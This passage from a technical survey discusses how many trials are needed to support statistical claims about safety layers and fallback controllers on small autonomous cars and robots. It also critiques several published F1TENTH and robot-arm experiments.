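Jäger and colleagues found a similar problem on a physical robot. With a horizon of 0.5 s, their layer had no violations in 86 interventions when it used either of two fallback controllers alone. When it could choose between the two, it had 3 violations in 43 interventions. These occurred when the layer switched directly to the second fallback controller during a recovery. In the idealised simulation, using both had looked like an improvement because it let the main controller stay in control slightly longer. A trial with only one fallback controller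 would have missed the problem, and its result would not have applied to the version with two.

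## How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a team drives its car down a corridor five times with the safety layer on, and the car never touches a wall. A car that collides in 30% of its runs would also get through five runs without a collision about one time in six, so the team can't claim that the true collision rate is near zero. It can only rule out rates so high that five clean runs would be very unlikely.

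### Trials in which nothing collides

If the car collides with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Any rate above this bound would have produced a clean trial less than one time in twenty. For small $p$, the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

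| Clean runs | Upper bound on the collision rate | Shortcut $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

A bound of 45% doesn't mean that the car probably collides that often. It means that five runs cannot rule it out. To claim fewer than 1 collision in 1,000 runs, the team needs about 3,000 clean ones, which is 100 hours of work at two minutes per run. (At 99% confidence, the shortcut becomes $4.6/n$.)

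Few robotics experiments are anywhere near that size. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, surveys 13 recent papers with physical robots and finds that they typically have 10 to 20 runs per condition. None gives a confidence interval. If a safety layer has no collisions in 10 runs, its collision rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, or 14% if it has none in 20.

Continuous driving is measured in hours or kilometres instead of runs. If collisions occur at a constant rate, $T$ hours without a collision put that rate below $3/T$ per hour, so six such hours rule out a rate higher than one collision every two hours. Crashes on public roads are far rarer, so testing for them with the same formula would require more driving than any laboratory can do.

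### Trials with some collisions

When there are a few collisions, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For $k$ collisions in $n$ runs, its one-sided 95% upper bound is the collision rate at which $k$ or fewer collisions would occur 5% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% at each end instead.

The car that avoids the wall in 48 of 50 runs has an observed collision rate of 4%, and the two-sided interval goes from 0.5% to 13.7%. The textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable for rare events because it would put the lower end below zero here and would give an interval of zero width if there were no collisions.

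Each collision increases the number of runs needed to support a strict claim. A team that wants to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 runs if none ends in a collision, 4,740 if one does, and 6,300 if two do. The team should not restart the count after a collision. A car that collides in 1% of its runs will complete 300 clean ones in a row after about 1,940 runs on average, and anyone who saw only those 300 would conclude that its rate is below 1%. If the team changes the software after each collision, it has reason to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different system. But each new version then has its own 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, so the team should publish how many versions it tried.

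The same method works when testing is measured in hours instead of runs. Desai and colleagues' simulated drone crashed 34 times in 104 hours, which gives an exact interval of one crash every 2.2 to 4.4 hours.

Guidelines from robotics usually aim to estimate a success rate to within a set number of percentage points. Abuelsamen calculates that about 100 trials determine the rate to within 10 points in the worst case, when it is near 50%. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for 100 trials and about 30 points for 10 trials. A margin of 10 points may be good enough for a robot hand that succeeds half the time, but it would make an estimated collision rate of 2% useless.

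### Runs without a demand

Suppose a guarded car completes 100 ordinary runs without a collision, and only 4 of those runs contain a demand on the layer. At 95% confidence, the car's collision rate is below 3.0%, but the layer's failure rate on demand could still be as high as 53%. If one of the four demands had ended in a collision, that upper bound would be 75%. The other 96 runs would have ended safely without the layer, so they are evidence only that it rarely causes collisions of its own.

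To support a claim that the failure rate on demand is below 10%, the team needs 29 demands without a failure. At 4 demands per 100 runs, that takes about 725 ordinary runs. If the team injects a fault in every run, it takes 29 runs, provided that each fault would have caused a collision without the safety layer. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 demands without a failure, or about 7,500 ordinary runs.

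The count of demands may be uncertain even when it is large. For the same drone, the estimated failure rate on demand is 24%, with an interval from 17% to 32%, but that interval is calculated as if the count of 143 demands were exact. More flying would have narrowed the interval without settling which interventions were necessary.

### Comparing two arms

Suppose the team does five runs with the layer and five without it. The car collides in three of the runs without the layer and in none of the runs with it. Chance could easily have produced even this drop from 60% to 0% (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.17).

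If the layer made no difference, the three collisions would have happened anyway, and chance alone decided which arm they fell in. There are 120 ways to choose 3 runs out of 10. In 10 of them, all three collisions fall in the unguarded arm, and in another 10 they all fall in the guarded arm, an equally lopsided result. Chance therefore produces a split this extreme in 20 of 120 cases, or 17%. Researchers conventionally want this number, the p-value, to be below 5%. Four collisions against none would give 10 in 210, or 4.8%, just under that threshold. Five runs per arm are therefore enough to detect a layer that prevents almost all collisions when almost every unguarded run ends in one, but rarely enough to detect a smaller effect.

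Before the trial, the team can calculate its statistical power, the chance that a trial of a given size detects a difference that really exists. A common target is 80%. For true collision rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with mean $\bar{p}$, the normal approximation gives the number of runs per arm as

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

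where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5% and 0.84 to a power of 80%. The approximation is a little optimistic for low rates, so the last column of this table adds the usual correction for Fisher's test.

| True collision rate, without and with the layer | Runs per arm | Runs per arm, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 20 | 25 |
| 20% and 5% | 75 | 88 |
| 10% and 1% | 100 | 121 |
| 5% and 1% | 285 | 333 |
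| 1% and 0.1% | 1,060 | 1,270 |

Suppose a layer prevents three quarters of collisions, cutting the collision rate from 20% to 5%. A trial with only 20 runs per arm has about a 17% chance of producing a significant result.

A difference of a given size takes more trials to detect when the rates are near 50%. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Physical AI* that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per arm, while detecting a fall from 10% to 1% takes about 100. Comparing rates of rare collisions still takes many trials, because the difference between two small rates is small.

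When collisions are rare and both arms are large and equal in size, a layer that makes no difference leaves each collision equally likely to occur in either arm. Five collisions against none then give a p-value of 6.3%, and six against none give 3.1%. So even if the layer prevents every collision, the unguarded arm needs at least six before the difference is significant at the 5% level. That takes about 600 runs per arm if the unguarded car collides once in 100 runs, and about 6,000 if it collides once in 1,000. The easiest way to reduce these numbers is to deliberately create situations in which the layer has to intervene.

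A non-significant difference doesn't show that two arms are equal. If the guarded car and the fallback controller alone each complete 50 clean runs, either could still have a collision rate of up to 5.8%, and one could collide ten times as often as the other.

### Matched pairs and multiple comparisons

If the testers run both arms from the same starts, as they should, they can analyse the runs in pairs. *McNemar's test* uses only the pairs in which one car collided and the other didn't. It compares how often the unguarded car was the one that collided and how often it was the guarded car. The coin-toss rule applies here too, so six pairs in favour of the layer and none against it are enough for a significant result.

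The saving depends on how well the matching works. If the collision rate again falls from 20% to 5%, and the guarded car collides only from starts where the unguarded car also collides, then the outcomes differ in 15% of pairs, always in the guarded car's favor. In that case 52 pairs give 80% power, whereas an unmatched trial needs 75 to 88 runs per arm. If matching has no effect on the outcomes, the trial needs about 78 pairs, which is roughly as many runs as an unmatched trial.

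Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs can detect a 20-point difference in success rates, whereas two unmatched groups with rates of 40% and 60% would need about 97 runs each. To get 57, Abuelsamen assumes that the two controllers get different outcomes in 30% of the pairs, but papers on robot hands don't report this rate. A short pilot trial would give a better estimate of it.

Multiple comparisons further increase the number of runs needed. Comparing each pair of three arms on seven measures takes 21 tests. If these were independent and the layer did nothing, the chance of at least one significant result would be 66%. The team should therefore choose one main measure before the trial and report the others only descriptively.

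The simplest remedy for the comparisons that remain is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among them. With three comparisons, each is tested at the 1.7% level. The team then needs about 100 runs per arm instead of 75 to detect the fall from 20% to 5%, and about 128 with ten comparisons.

### Runs that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that runs are independent, given the collision rate. Physical trials often violate this assumption. A weak battery makes the car brake late all afternoon, and a badly calibrated scanner misplaces every wall until someone recalibrates it. Gao and colleagues also mention shared operators and continuous operation as sources of correlation.

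Statisticians describe the loss with the *intraclass correlation* $\rho$, which is 0 if runs within a session are no more alike than runs from different sessions, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. A trial with $m$ runs per session is worth only as much as an independent trial with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

runs. Suppose a team completes 200 clean runs in ten sessions of 20. If the runs were independent, the collision rate would be below 1.5%. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 200 runs are worth about 69 and the bound is 4.3%. With $\rho = 1$, they are worth ten and the bound is 26%. Unfortunately, a trial without collisions can't provide an estimate of $\rho$, so the team has to take it from earlier trials or vary it and show how much the result depends on it.

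The problem is worst when the vehicle never resets. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator from Holiday Robotics for repeated factory work, treats a continuous shift as one run containing many jobs, each of which starts from whatever state the last one left. It warns that counting these jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. Testers can instead count whole runs or adjust for the grouping, but the standard adjustments can be unreliable with few runs. The same applies to a car that drives twenty laps without stopping.

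Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot had 3 violations in 43 interventions with two fallback controllers, and none in 86 with only one. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 3.5%, but this is too low because the test treats the interventions as independent, and the robot made many of them during a single drive. The violations occurred during a switch between the two fallback controllers, which is better evidence than the count.

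A simple and robust analysis reduces each session to one result. If every session contains both arms in random order, the team can count the sessions in which the guarded car collided less often. The p-value is 2.1% if that happens in nine sessions out of ten, and 11% if it happens in eight. This method discards some information, but it only requires the sessions to be independent of each other, however strongly the runs within a session are correlated.

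What to count also depends on how far the claim is meant to reach:

| Claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| This car with this network rarely collides on this track | Runs, spread over several days and batteries |
| It rarely collides on tracks of this kind | Tracks |
| Networks trained in this way are safe with this layer | Separately trained networks |
| Cars built to this design are safe | Cars |

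Abuelsamen applies this principle to robot hands and objects they have never handled. The number of objects tested determines the precision, and a claim to within 10 points takes 93. For the same reason, a team can learn a lot about three tracks from 300 clean runs on them, but almost nothing about a fourth. Likewise, if five separately trained networks each complete 100 clean runs, each has a collision rate below 3%. But because the team has tried only five networks, up to 45% of those trained by the same recipe could still have a higher rate.

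### Stopping early

A team that applies Fisher's test after every few runs, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, raises its probability of a false positive. With five evenly spaced checks, that probability is about 14% instead of 5%. Adding runs after a disappointing result has a similar effect. *Sequential tests* allow a team to check repeatedly and stop early, which can avoid unnecessary crashes. They require stronger evidence at each check, so that the probability of a false positive over the whole trial stays within the limit.

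Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one called STEP for comparing two robot controllers by success or failure. For a safety layer, success can mean a run without a collision. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before the trial, the team chooses the permitted error, usually 5%, and the largest number of runs per arm it can afford, say 50.
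2. It spreads the permitted error evenly over the trial, which allows 0.1% for each pair of runs.
3. For every possible score after every pair, a program calculates how likely that score would be if both controllers were equally good. It does this for a whole range of success rates, because nobody knows the true one.
4. The program then marks as many scores as it can as stopping points, beginning in effect with the least likely ones, without letting the total error exceed the amount allowed so far. This happens before the first run.
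5. During the trial, the team looks up the score after each pair. It stops if the score is marked and otherwise continues. If it reaches the maximum without hitting a stopping point, the trial is undecided.

In one hardware experiment, two robot controllers folded a towel with success rates of 56% and 92%. The sequential test STEP needed 19 runs per controller to distinguish them, while the original trial used 50. With a maximum of 500 runs instead of 50, STEP needed 23, so a high limit adds few runs. In another experiment, with success rates of 59% and 68%, 100 runs per controller were not enough. Snyder and colleagues estimate that 500 would have been enough. STEP needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential tests.

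A binary outcome discards a lot of information, since a car that brushes the wall and a car that hits it head-on both count as one collision. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to graded scores between 0 and 1. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets. The team starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a fraction $b$ of it on the new controller in each pair of runs. If the new controller scores $r_1$ and the old one $r_0$, the capital is multiplied by

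$$1 + b\,(r_1 - r_0), \qquad 0 \le b \le 1.$$

The stake may depend on earlier results but not on the current pair. If the new controller is no better than the old one, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20 and conclude, with an error of at most 5%, that the new controller is better. (For a different error limit $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$.)

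With $b = 0.5$ and a steady lead of 0.3, the capital grows by 15% per pair and reaches 20 after 22 pairs. If the team scores only collisions, most pairs are ties and leave the capital unchanged. Each pair in which only the unguarded car collides multiplies the capital by 1.5, so reaching 20 takes eight such pairs. Raising the stake to $b = 1$ would cut that to five, but a single pair in which only the guarded car collides would reduce the capital to zero permanently.

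Across five tasks with physical robot arms, comparisons using graded scores needed about 45% fewer trials than fixed batches of 50 per condition, and 24% to 30% fewer than sequential tests with binary outcomes. In the apple-cutting task, the comparison was still undecided after 50 runs per condition with binary outcomes, but 29 were enough with graded scores.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) improves on the Bonferroni correction for trials of more than two controllers by reusing the permitted error. If a trial with three arms has a 5% error limit and divides it equally, each of the three comparisons starts with 1.7%. The comparison between the unguarded and the guarded car will probably be the easiest, and once it is settled, its share passes to the other two, which then have 2.5% each. When one of these is settled too, the last has the full 5%. The method also directs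 new runs to the controllers that are still hard to separate. The team must fix the rules for passing on the error before the trial. It can use simulation results to choose the initial shares, and if the simulation is misleading, the trial may take longer but the error limit still holds.

AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than a sequential Bonferroni correction, but the reduction varies a lot. On artificial data with up to 5,000 runs per controller, it was 37% for ten controllers and 8% for five. A safety-layer experiment with three arms has few comparisons among which to redistribute the allowed error, so AnyRank may not reduce the number of runs much.

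### What carries over to rare collisions

Researchers developed these tests largely on robot arms that fold towels or stack cubes, where both success and failure are common. The guarantee against false positives also applies to collisions, because it holds for any success rate. The tests may not reduce the number of runs as much for collisions, because the reductions came mostly from comparisons with large differences in success rate.

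One of STEP's simulated tasks, stacking cubes, is a better guide. One controller succeeded in 3% of its runs and the other never did. Statistically, this is the same as comparing an unguarded car that collides in 3% of its runs with a guarded one that never does. With an error limit of 1%, STEP needed 225 runs per arm out of a planned 500. At a rate of 3%, 225 runs contain about seven events, which is also how many a coin-toss calculation requires at that limit. So the test cut the planned trial by more than half, but it still needed about seven events. The choice of test matters more here than for common outcomes. On the same data, a sequential test based on the normal approximation needed 417 runs per arm, and one that sets no maximum length needed 329.

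Early stopping is especially useful with vehicles, because each run avoided in the unguarded arm may prevent damage to a car. But these tests only compare the arms, and a team that also wants to state a collision rate can't simply apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to a trial it stopped because of the results. It needs a *confidence sequence*, an interval that stays valid whenever the trial ends, which is wider than the Clopper–Pearson interval.

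Sequential tests also require independent runs. If the battery was weak during the first 15 pairs, all of those pairs may favor the same arm because of it, and the test will stop too soon. Matching the arms within each pair helps against drift that affects both equally, but not against a weak battery that hurts only the faster car. One precaution is to treat a whole session as one step of the test, though this makes the trial longer.

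### Learning from near misses

Recording only the number of collisions seems wasteful, because a car that stopped with a metre to spare and one that stopped with a centimetre both count as zero. Recording the smallest margin in each run, which is the free distance minus the stopping distance, preserves the difference.

The margin can serve as a graded score. To use it in N-SCORE, the team might count everything above 1 m as 1 m, and a collision as 0. However, the test then compares average margins, and a layer can improve the average while making collisions more frequent. For example, if the unguarded car always keeps a 0.5 m margin, and the guarded car keeps 0.9 m in 95 of 100 runs but collides in the other 5, the guarded car still has the better average, about 0.86 m.

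*Extreme-value theory* offers a way to estimate the collision rate itself. It concerns the far end of a distribution, beyond most or all of the data. The team picks a threshold, say 0.2 m, and looks only at the runs whose smallest margin was below it. For a wide range of distributions, the amount $x$ by which a run falls short of a sufficiently low threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution,

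$$P(\text{shortfall} > x) = \left(1 + \frac{k\,x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $k$ the shape of the tail. (For $k = 0$, the formula becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$.) The team estimates $\sigma$ and $k$ from the near misses and extends the curve to a shortfall of 0.2 m, where the margin is zero and the car can no longer stop in time.

Suppose 20 of 200 clean runs fall below the threshold, and the fit gives $\sigma = 0.05$ m and $k = 0$. The chance that such a near miss reaches zero is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. Since 10% of the runs are near misses, the estimated collision rate is about 1 in 550. The rule of three gives only an upper bound of 1 in 67.

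That estimate depends heavily on $k$, though, and with 20 near misses the standard error of $k$ is about 0.2. If $k$ is really 0.25 and $\sigma$ is unchanged, the collision rate is 1 in 160. If $k$ is $-0.25$, the curve ends exactly at zero margin and the estimated rate is zero. These cases are hard to tell apart with so little data. The team is relying on an assumed tail shape in place of more runs, and should at least report the result for several plausible shapes.

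A more fundamental objection is that near misses and collisions may have different causes. A good racing controller passes close to the wall on purpose, so it may have many small margins without being likely to crash. A crash can also come from a fault that doesn't affect the margins at other times. In all 34 crashes of Desai and colleagues' drone, the computer failed to start the fallback controller in time. If such a fault occurs once in a thousand interventions, no curve fitted to the margins from the other 999 will predict it.

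A safety layer makes this worse because it is designed to cut off the tail of small margins. The monitor takes over at a set margin, so in most runs the smallest margin will be close to that value. Much smaller margins come from a late switch, a wrong distance measurement or a slippery floor. Margins from ordinary interventions therefore measure only how well the layer performs when it functions correctly.

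The team can check the method on the unguarded car, which collides often enough for its collision rate to be measured directly. It fits the curve to the runs without a collision, correcting for the excluded collisions, and compares the predicted collision rate with the measured one. If the two disagree, the team should drop the method. Agreement is encouraging for that car, but the guarded car's tail has a different shape, and only provoked demands can produce enough failures to check the method there.

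## Trials on small cars

Most trials in this section use the F1TENTH platform (also written F1/10), a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner and a small onboard computer. A car this size can hit a wall at 1 m/s without hurting anybody, so a laboratory can let the learned controller drive without a safety layer, though few teams have done this on a physical track.

### Eighty runs without a collision

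The largest physical trial comes from Vanderbilt University. In the 2022 conference paper *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues put four learned controllers behind the same safety layer. Two imitate recorded driving. One of these is a vision network with 1.6 million parameters, and the other is a small network that steers using nine laser distances. The remaining two learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). One has the same design as the small network and was trained with soft actor-critic, and the other is a linear controller that multiplies 271 laser distances by fixed weights. All four only steer, while the car holds a constant speed. The fallback controller steers towards the widest gap it can find.

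The team started with 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute, 30 for each combination of controller, speed (0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s), computing-time limit, and track (with or without six traffic cones). The guarded car collided in 93 runs, or 6.5%. Of these collisions, 53 happened with the two imitating networks at 1.5 m/s. The car collided in 22% of the 240 runs in that group and in 3.3% of all other runs. The team did not run the simulated car without the layer, so these runs don't show how many collisions the layer prevented.

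The team did 80 runs on the physical track, which has a 13 m lap, and the car never collided. By the formula for clean runs, its collision rate is below 3.7% per run at 95% confidence. Each learned controller had only 20 runs, so its individual bound is 14%. Even if every run lasted the full minute, 80 minutes of driving would rule out only rates above one collision every 27 minutes.

The physical runs also left out much of what had made the simulation difficult. The track had no obstacles, because the laboratory was too small for them, and the car drove only at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, not at 1.5. At the two lower speeds, the simulated car had collided in at most 40 of 960 runs (4.2%), even though half of those runs had cones on the track. The lack of collisions in the physical runs is therefore no evidence that the real car was safer than the simulated one.

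The share of control matters even more. The simulated figures here are for the track without cones, and the ranges for the physical car cover two computing-time limits:

| Learned controller | Simulated, 0.5 m/s | Physical, 0.5 m/s | Simulated, 1.0 m/s | Physical, 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision network | 94% | 12% | 79% | 9–10% |
| Small imitating network | 99% | 21–24% | 95% | 14–18% |
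| Soft actor-critic network | 50% | 16–26% | 11% | 10–13% |
| Linear controller | 69% | 16–21% | 50% | 20–24% |

Across all the physical combinations, the learned controllers drove an average of 17% of the time, about 13 of the 80 minutes. Musau and colleagues attribute this low share mainly to the narrow track. Most of it is less than a metre wide, while the simulated track is at least 2 m wide everywhere. Their monitor assumes the car holds its current steering angle for a full second, and in a narrow corridor many fixed angles lead into a wall.

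The 80 runs are mostly evidence that a gap-following controller can lap an empty track slowly. A car running only the fallback controller might well have had the same record, but the trial did not test this. The fallback controller has not been proven safe either. The team chose it because it avoids obstacles well in practice, and acknowledges that the car could enter a state from which every path ends in a collision.

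### The same laboratory without a safety layer

*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, a companion study by Hamilton, Musau and colleagues, provides something close to the missing control arm. It tested four networks without a safety layer on a physical track of the same length, giving each network ten runs of up to a minute.

| Network | Collisions in 10 runs | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
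| Imitation, trained on one track | 0 | 53.9 m |
| Imitation, trained on three tracks | 10 | 5.8 m |
| Deep deterministic policy gradient (reinforcement learning) | 10 | 2.0 m |
| Soft actor-critic (reinforcement learning) | 0 | 61.8 m |

The one-track imitation network and the soft actor-critic network have the same inputs and layers as two of the controllers in the guarded trial, though they may not be the same trained networks. If they behave alike, up to half of the 80 guarded runs may have contained hardly any demands. The imitation network drove four clean laps per run on its own, yet behind the layer a network of the same design kept control for only 14–18% of the time at 1 m/s. Most of those interventions were probably needless. (Ten clean runs still allow a collision rate of up to 26%, so a few may have been useful.)

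The soft actor-critic network had no recorded collisions in its ten physical runs, but it scraped along the wall 4.7 times per run on average. Hamilton and colleagues counted scrapes as collisions in simulation but not on the physical track, because they did no damage and the racing rules allow them. By the simulation's definition, the network would have collided in all ten physical runs, because the number of scrapes varied too little between runs for any run to have had none.

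A trial of a safety layer needs networks like the two that crashed in every run. In simulation at 1 m/s, the network trained on three tracks had no collisions on any of them when they were free of obstacles. On the physical track, which also had no obstacles, it hit the wall before completing the first turn in all ten runs. With the layer active, each of these runs would probably have contained a demand. However, the network covered the same distance each time to within a centimetre, so the ten crashes are closer to one demand than to ten. Varying the starting position would have fixed this.

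### Racing against other cars

In the longer journal version of the Vanderbilt work, Musau and colleagues compare the car with and without the safety layer, but only in simulation. They used the physical runs to measure computing time. In simulation, they tested three controllers at three speeds, with and without obstacles, and with two or three opponents, doing five one-minute runs in each of the 36 configurations. Only one controller, a vision network, is learned. Of the other two, *pure pursuit* follows a fixed line along the middle of the track, and the *disparity extender* steers towards the widest gap. The fallback controller is a cautious disparity extender that never exceeds 0.3 m/s and stops when an obstacle is closer than 0.5 m.

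The paper gives collisions as percentages for each configuration. Converted into runs and added up, they come to:

| Controller | Collisions without the layer | Collisions with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Vision network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Pure pursuit | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Disparity extender | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Total | 81 of 180 | 22 of 180 |

The layer clearly reduced the vision network's collisions. Fisher's test on the 60 runs per arm gives a p-value below one in a million, but the five runs in each configuration are probably too similar to count as independent. The guarded network collided less often in nine of the 12 configurations and equally often in the other three, which gives a p-value of 0.004 when each configuration counts once. This is the best evidence from the Vanderbilt trials that a switching layer prevents collisions by a learned controller.

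These results are weaker evidence for using the learned controller in the first place. The disparity extender had 6 collisions without the safety layer, compared with 12 for the vision network with the layer. It had fewer at each of the three speeds (0, 1 and 5 against 1, 4 and 7). The difference could be chance (p is about 0.2), but the results give no reason to prefer the guarded network if the only goal is to avoid collisions. Pure pursuit with the layer had the best record, and that combination uses no machine learning.

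At 0.5 m/s with two opponents, the disparity extender had no collisions in ten runs when it drove alone, but unexpectedly collided in all ten runs with the layer (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.00001). Musau and colleagues report these numbers without explaining them. They write that the layer meaningfully reduced this controller's collisions, but in their tables the total rose from 6 to 10.

The test is again too optimistic because the runs were nearly identical. Within each configuration, the share of commands that the monitor rated safe varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The ten collisions therefore amount to two results, one with obstacles and one without. Still, the crashes repeated so reliably that their cause would be worth finding.

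The layer may have made the car too slow. The opponents drove at 0.5 m/s, and the monitor rated only about 17.5% of the commands safe in these two configurations. If the fallback controller drove at 0.3 m/s the rest of the time, the car averaged 0.34 m/s, and an opponent behind it would have gained about 10 m in a minute. The same estimate for the disparity extender's other ten configurations gives 0.44 to 0.50 m/s, so an opponent would have gained at most 3.4 m in a minute. The guarded car had no collisions in any of those ten. If low speed was the cause, the layer created the collisions in the other two. This is only a guess, though, and the opponents were supposed to steer around other cars. Musau and colleagues have published their simulation files, so somebody could check by replaying the runs.

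Without the safety layer, the cars collided about equally often with two opponents (40 of 90 runs) and with three (41 of 90). With the layer, all 22 collisions happened with two opponents. The vision network accounted for 12 of these, in 30 runs, and had none in its 30 runs with three opponents. It's hard to see why an extra opponent would make a car with the layer safer, so the two set-ups may have differed in another way, such as the starting positions. Until the cause is known, the overall reduction from 81 collisions to 22 is a poor guide to how the layer would perform in a different race.

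### A verified fallback controller

Genin, Dietrich and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built a fallback controller with a proof of safety, whereas the Vanderbilt team assumed that its fallback was safe. The proof allows for bounded uncertainty in how the vehicle and the moving obstacles behave. The group adapted the controller, described in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance* (2023), from its earlier work on collision avoidance for aircraft and tested it in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle.

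The main controller plans a path among pedestrians and other vehicles by minimising a single number that combines progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles. It can therefore give up safety margin to make more progress, and a little noise may then cause a collision, so it places realistic demands on the safety layer. The fallback controller intervenes only in critical states, where only a limited set of actions still guarantees that the vehicle can avoid later collisions.

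Genin and colleagues report that the fallback controller significantly reduced the number of collisions in "stressing simulation scenarios". They mention this reduction only for the simulations in the abstract, but write in the introduction that the vehicle tests showed it too. If collisions were reduced but not eliminated while the layer was active, a premise of the proof must have been false in the scenarios where they still occurred, for example because an obstacle moved faster than the assumed limit. If the fallback controller had been unverified, a fault in the controller could also have explained the remaining collisions.

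### Blending instead of switching

Sometimes the fallback controller is not reliable enough to take over. *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots* (Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem on DeepNNCar, a one-tenth-scale car that costs about $418. The learned controller is a neural network that steers using a webcam image and the car's speed. The fallback, called the supervisor, is a conventional lane detector that classifies the track ahead as straight, left or right and steers 0°, 30° left or 30° right to match. The detector classified 89.6% of test images correctly. The network was safer on straights and the supervisor was safer in bends, so neither was suited to full control.

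The team therefore combined the two steering commands:

$$\delta = w_L\,\delta_L + w_S\,\delta_S,$$

where $\delta_L$ is the network's steering angle, $\delta_S$ is the supervisor's, and the weights add up to 1. In the simpler version, the network drives alone while the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, the weights are 0.8 for the network and 0.2 for the supervisor, and the car slows down. In the other version, a reinforcement learner chooses the speed and the weights for each part of the track. It gave the network about 95% of the steering on straights and 80% in bends.

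Unlike switching, blending limits the damage from a faulty supervisor but never gives a correct one full control. If the track bends right, the supervisor steers 30° right, and the network mistakenly steers 30° left, then weights of 0.8 for the network and 0.2 for the supervisor steer the car 18° left, off the track. A Simplex layer would apply the supervisor's full 30° to the right. But if the lane detector mistakes a straight for a right-hand bend while the network correctly steers straight, a layer that switched to the supervisor would turn the wheels 30° right, while the blend would turn them only 6°.

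Other blending designs let the fallback controller's weight rise to 1 near danger. Jäger and colleagues point out that these are still hard to prove safe, because the two commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the car straight into it.

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested four setups on the physical car: the network alone, the supervisor alone and the two blends. The car drove ten laps of an indoor track with each setup, and the team counted how often it left the track. It did so 40% less often with the simpler blend than with the network alone, and 60% less often with the learned blend.

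This trial has a better set of comparison arms than most, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The plotted counts at each speed are no higher than about a dozen. A fall from ten departures to four is a 60% reduction, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. The single controllers also drove at fixed speeds, while the blends chose their own, and the team sorted the blends' departures by speed afterwards. A blend could therefore have few departures at 0.65 m/s because it seldom drove at that speed, even if it steered badly. The team also tuned the weights on the same track it used for the test.

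The trial had no switching arm, so it can't show whether blending is better than Simplex. Blending may well be better with a supervisor that misreads one image in ten.

### How often the unguarded controller crashes

The remaining car trials differ most in how often the controller crashes without a layer, and this largely determines what they can prove.

At one extreme, the controller rarely crashes even without a safety layer. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) simulates an F1TENTH car driving down a cluttered track 50 m long and 4 m wide. At 3.5 m/s, the planner crashes in 1 of 200 runs with or without the safety filter. Crashes are so rare that even a perfect filter would need about 1,200 runs per arm to show a significant improvement. When the filter was instead paired with a learned controller that had trained on an empty track and had no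 information about obstacles, the success rate was 3 to 6 percentage points lower because the car sometimes stalled. The paper recommends using the filter with a planner that accounts for obstacles. This is sensible engineering, but at 3.5 m/s that combination provides the least evidence about the filter's effect.

*Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) tested far too few laps to support its claim that its safety filter works. Over five laps, apparently in simulation, the learned controller averaged 0.4 collisions per lap without the filter and 0.2 with it, or two collisions against one. Chance could just as easily have produced this difference. If the true rates were 0.4 and 0.2, the trial would need about 120 laps per arm for 80% power. The five laps are more informative about how the filter affects driving. The average time rose only from 40.4 to 40.6 s,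 though the average steering rate more than doubled.

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports 30 drives with a safety filter and 30 without, using an F1TENTH car that was apparently simulated. Without the filter, the car crashed every time, after 36 m on average. With the filter, it never crashed and covered 187 m in 25 seconds. Chance cannot explain this difference. Because every unfiltered drive ended in a crash, the 30 filtered drives also put the filter's failure rate when needed below 9.5%. However, all drives began in states that the method had classified as safe, so the trial did not test how the filter handles an unsafe start.

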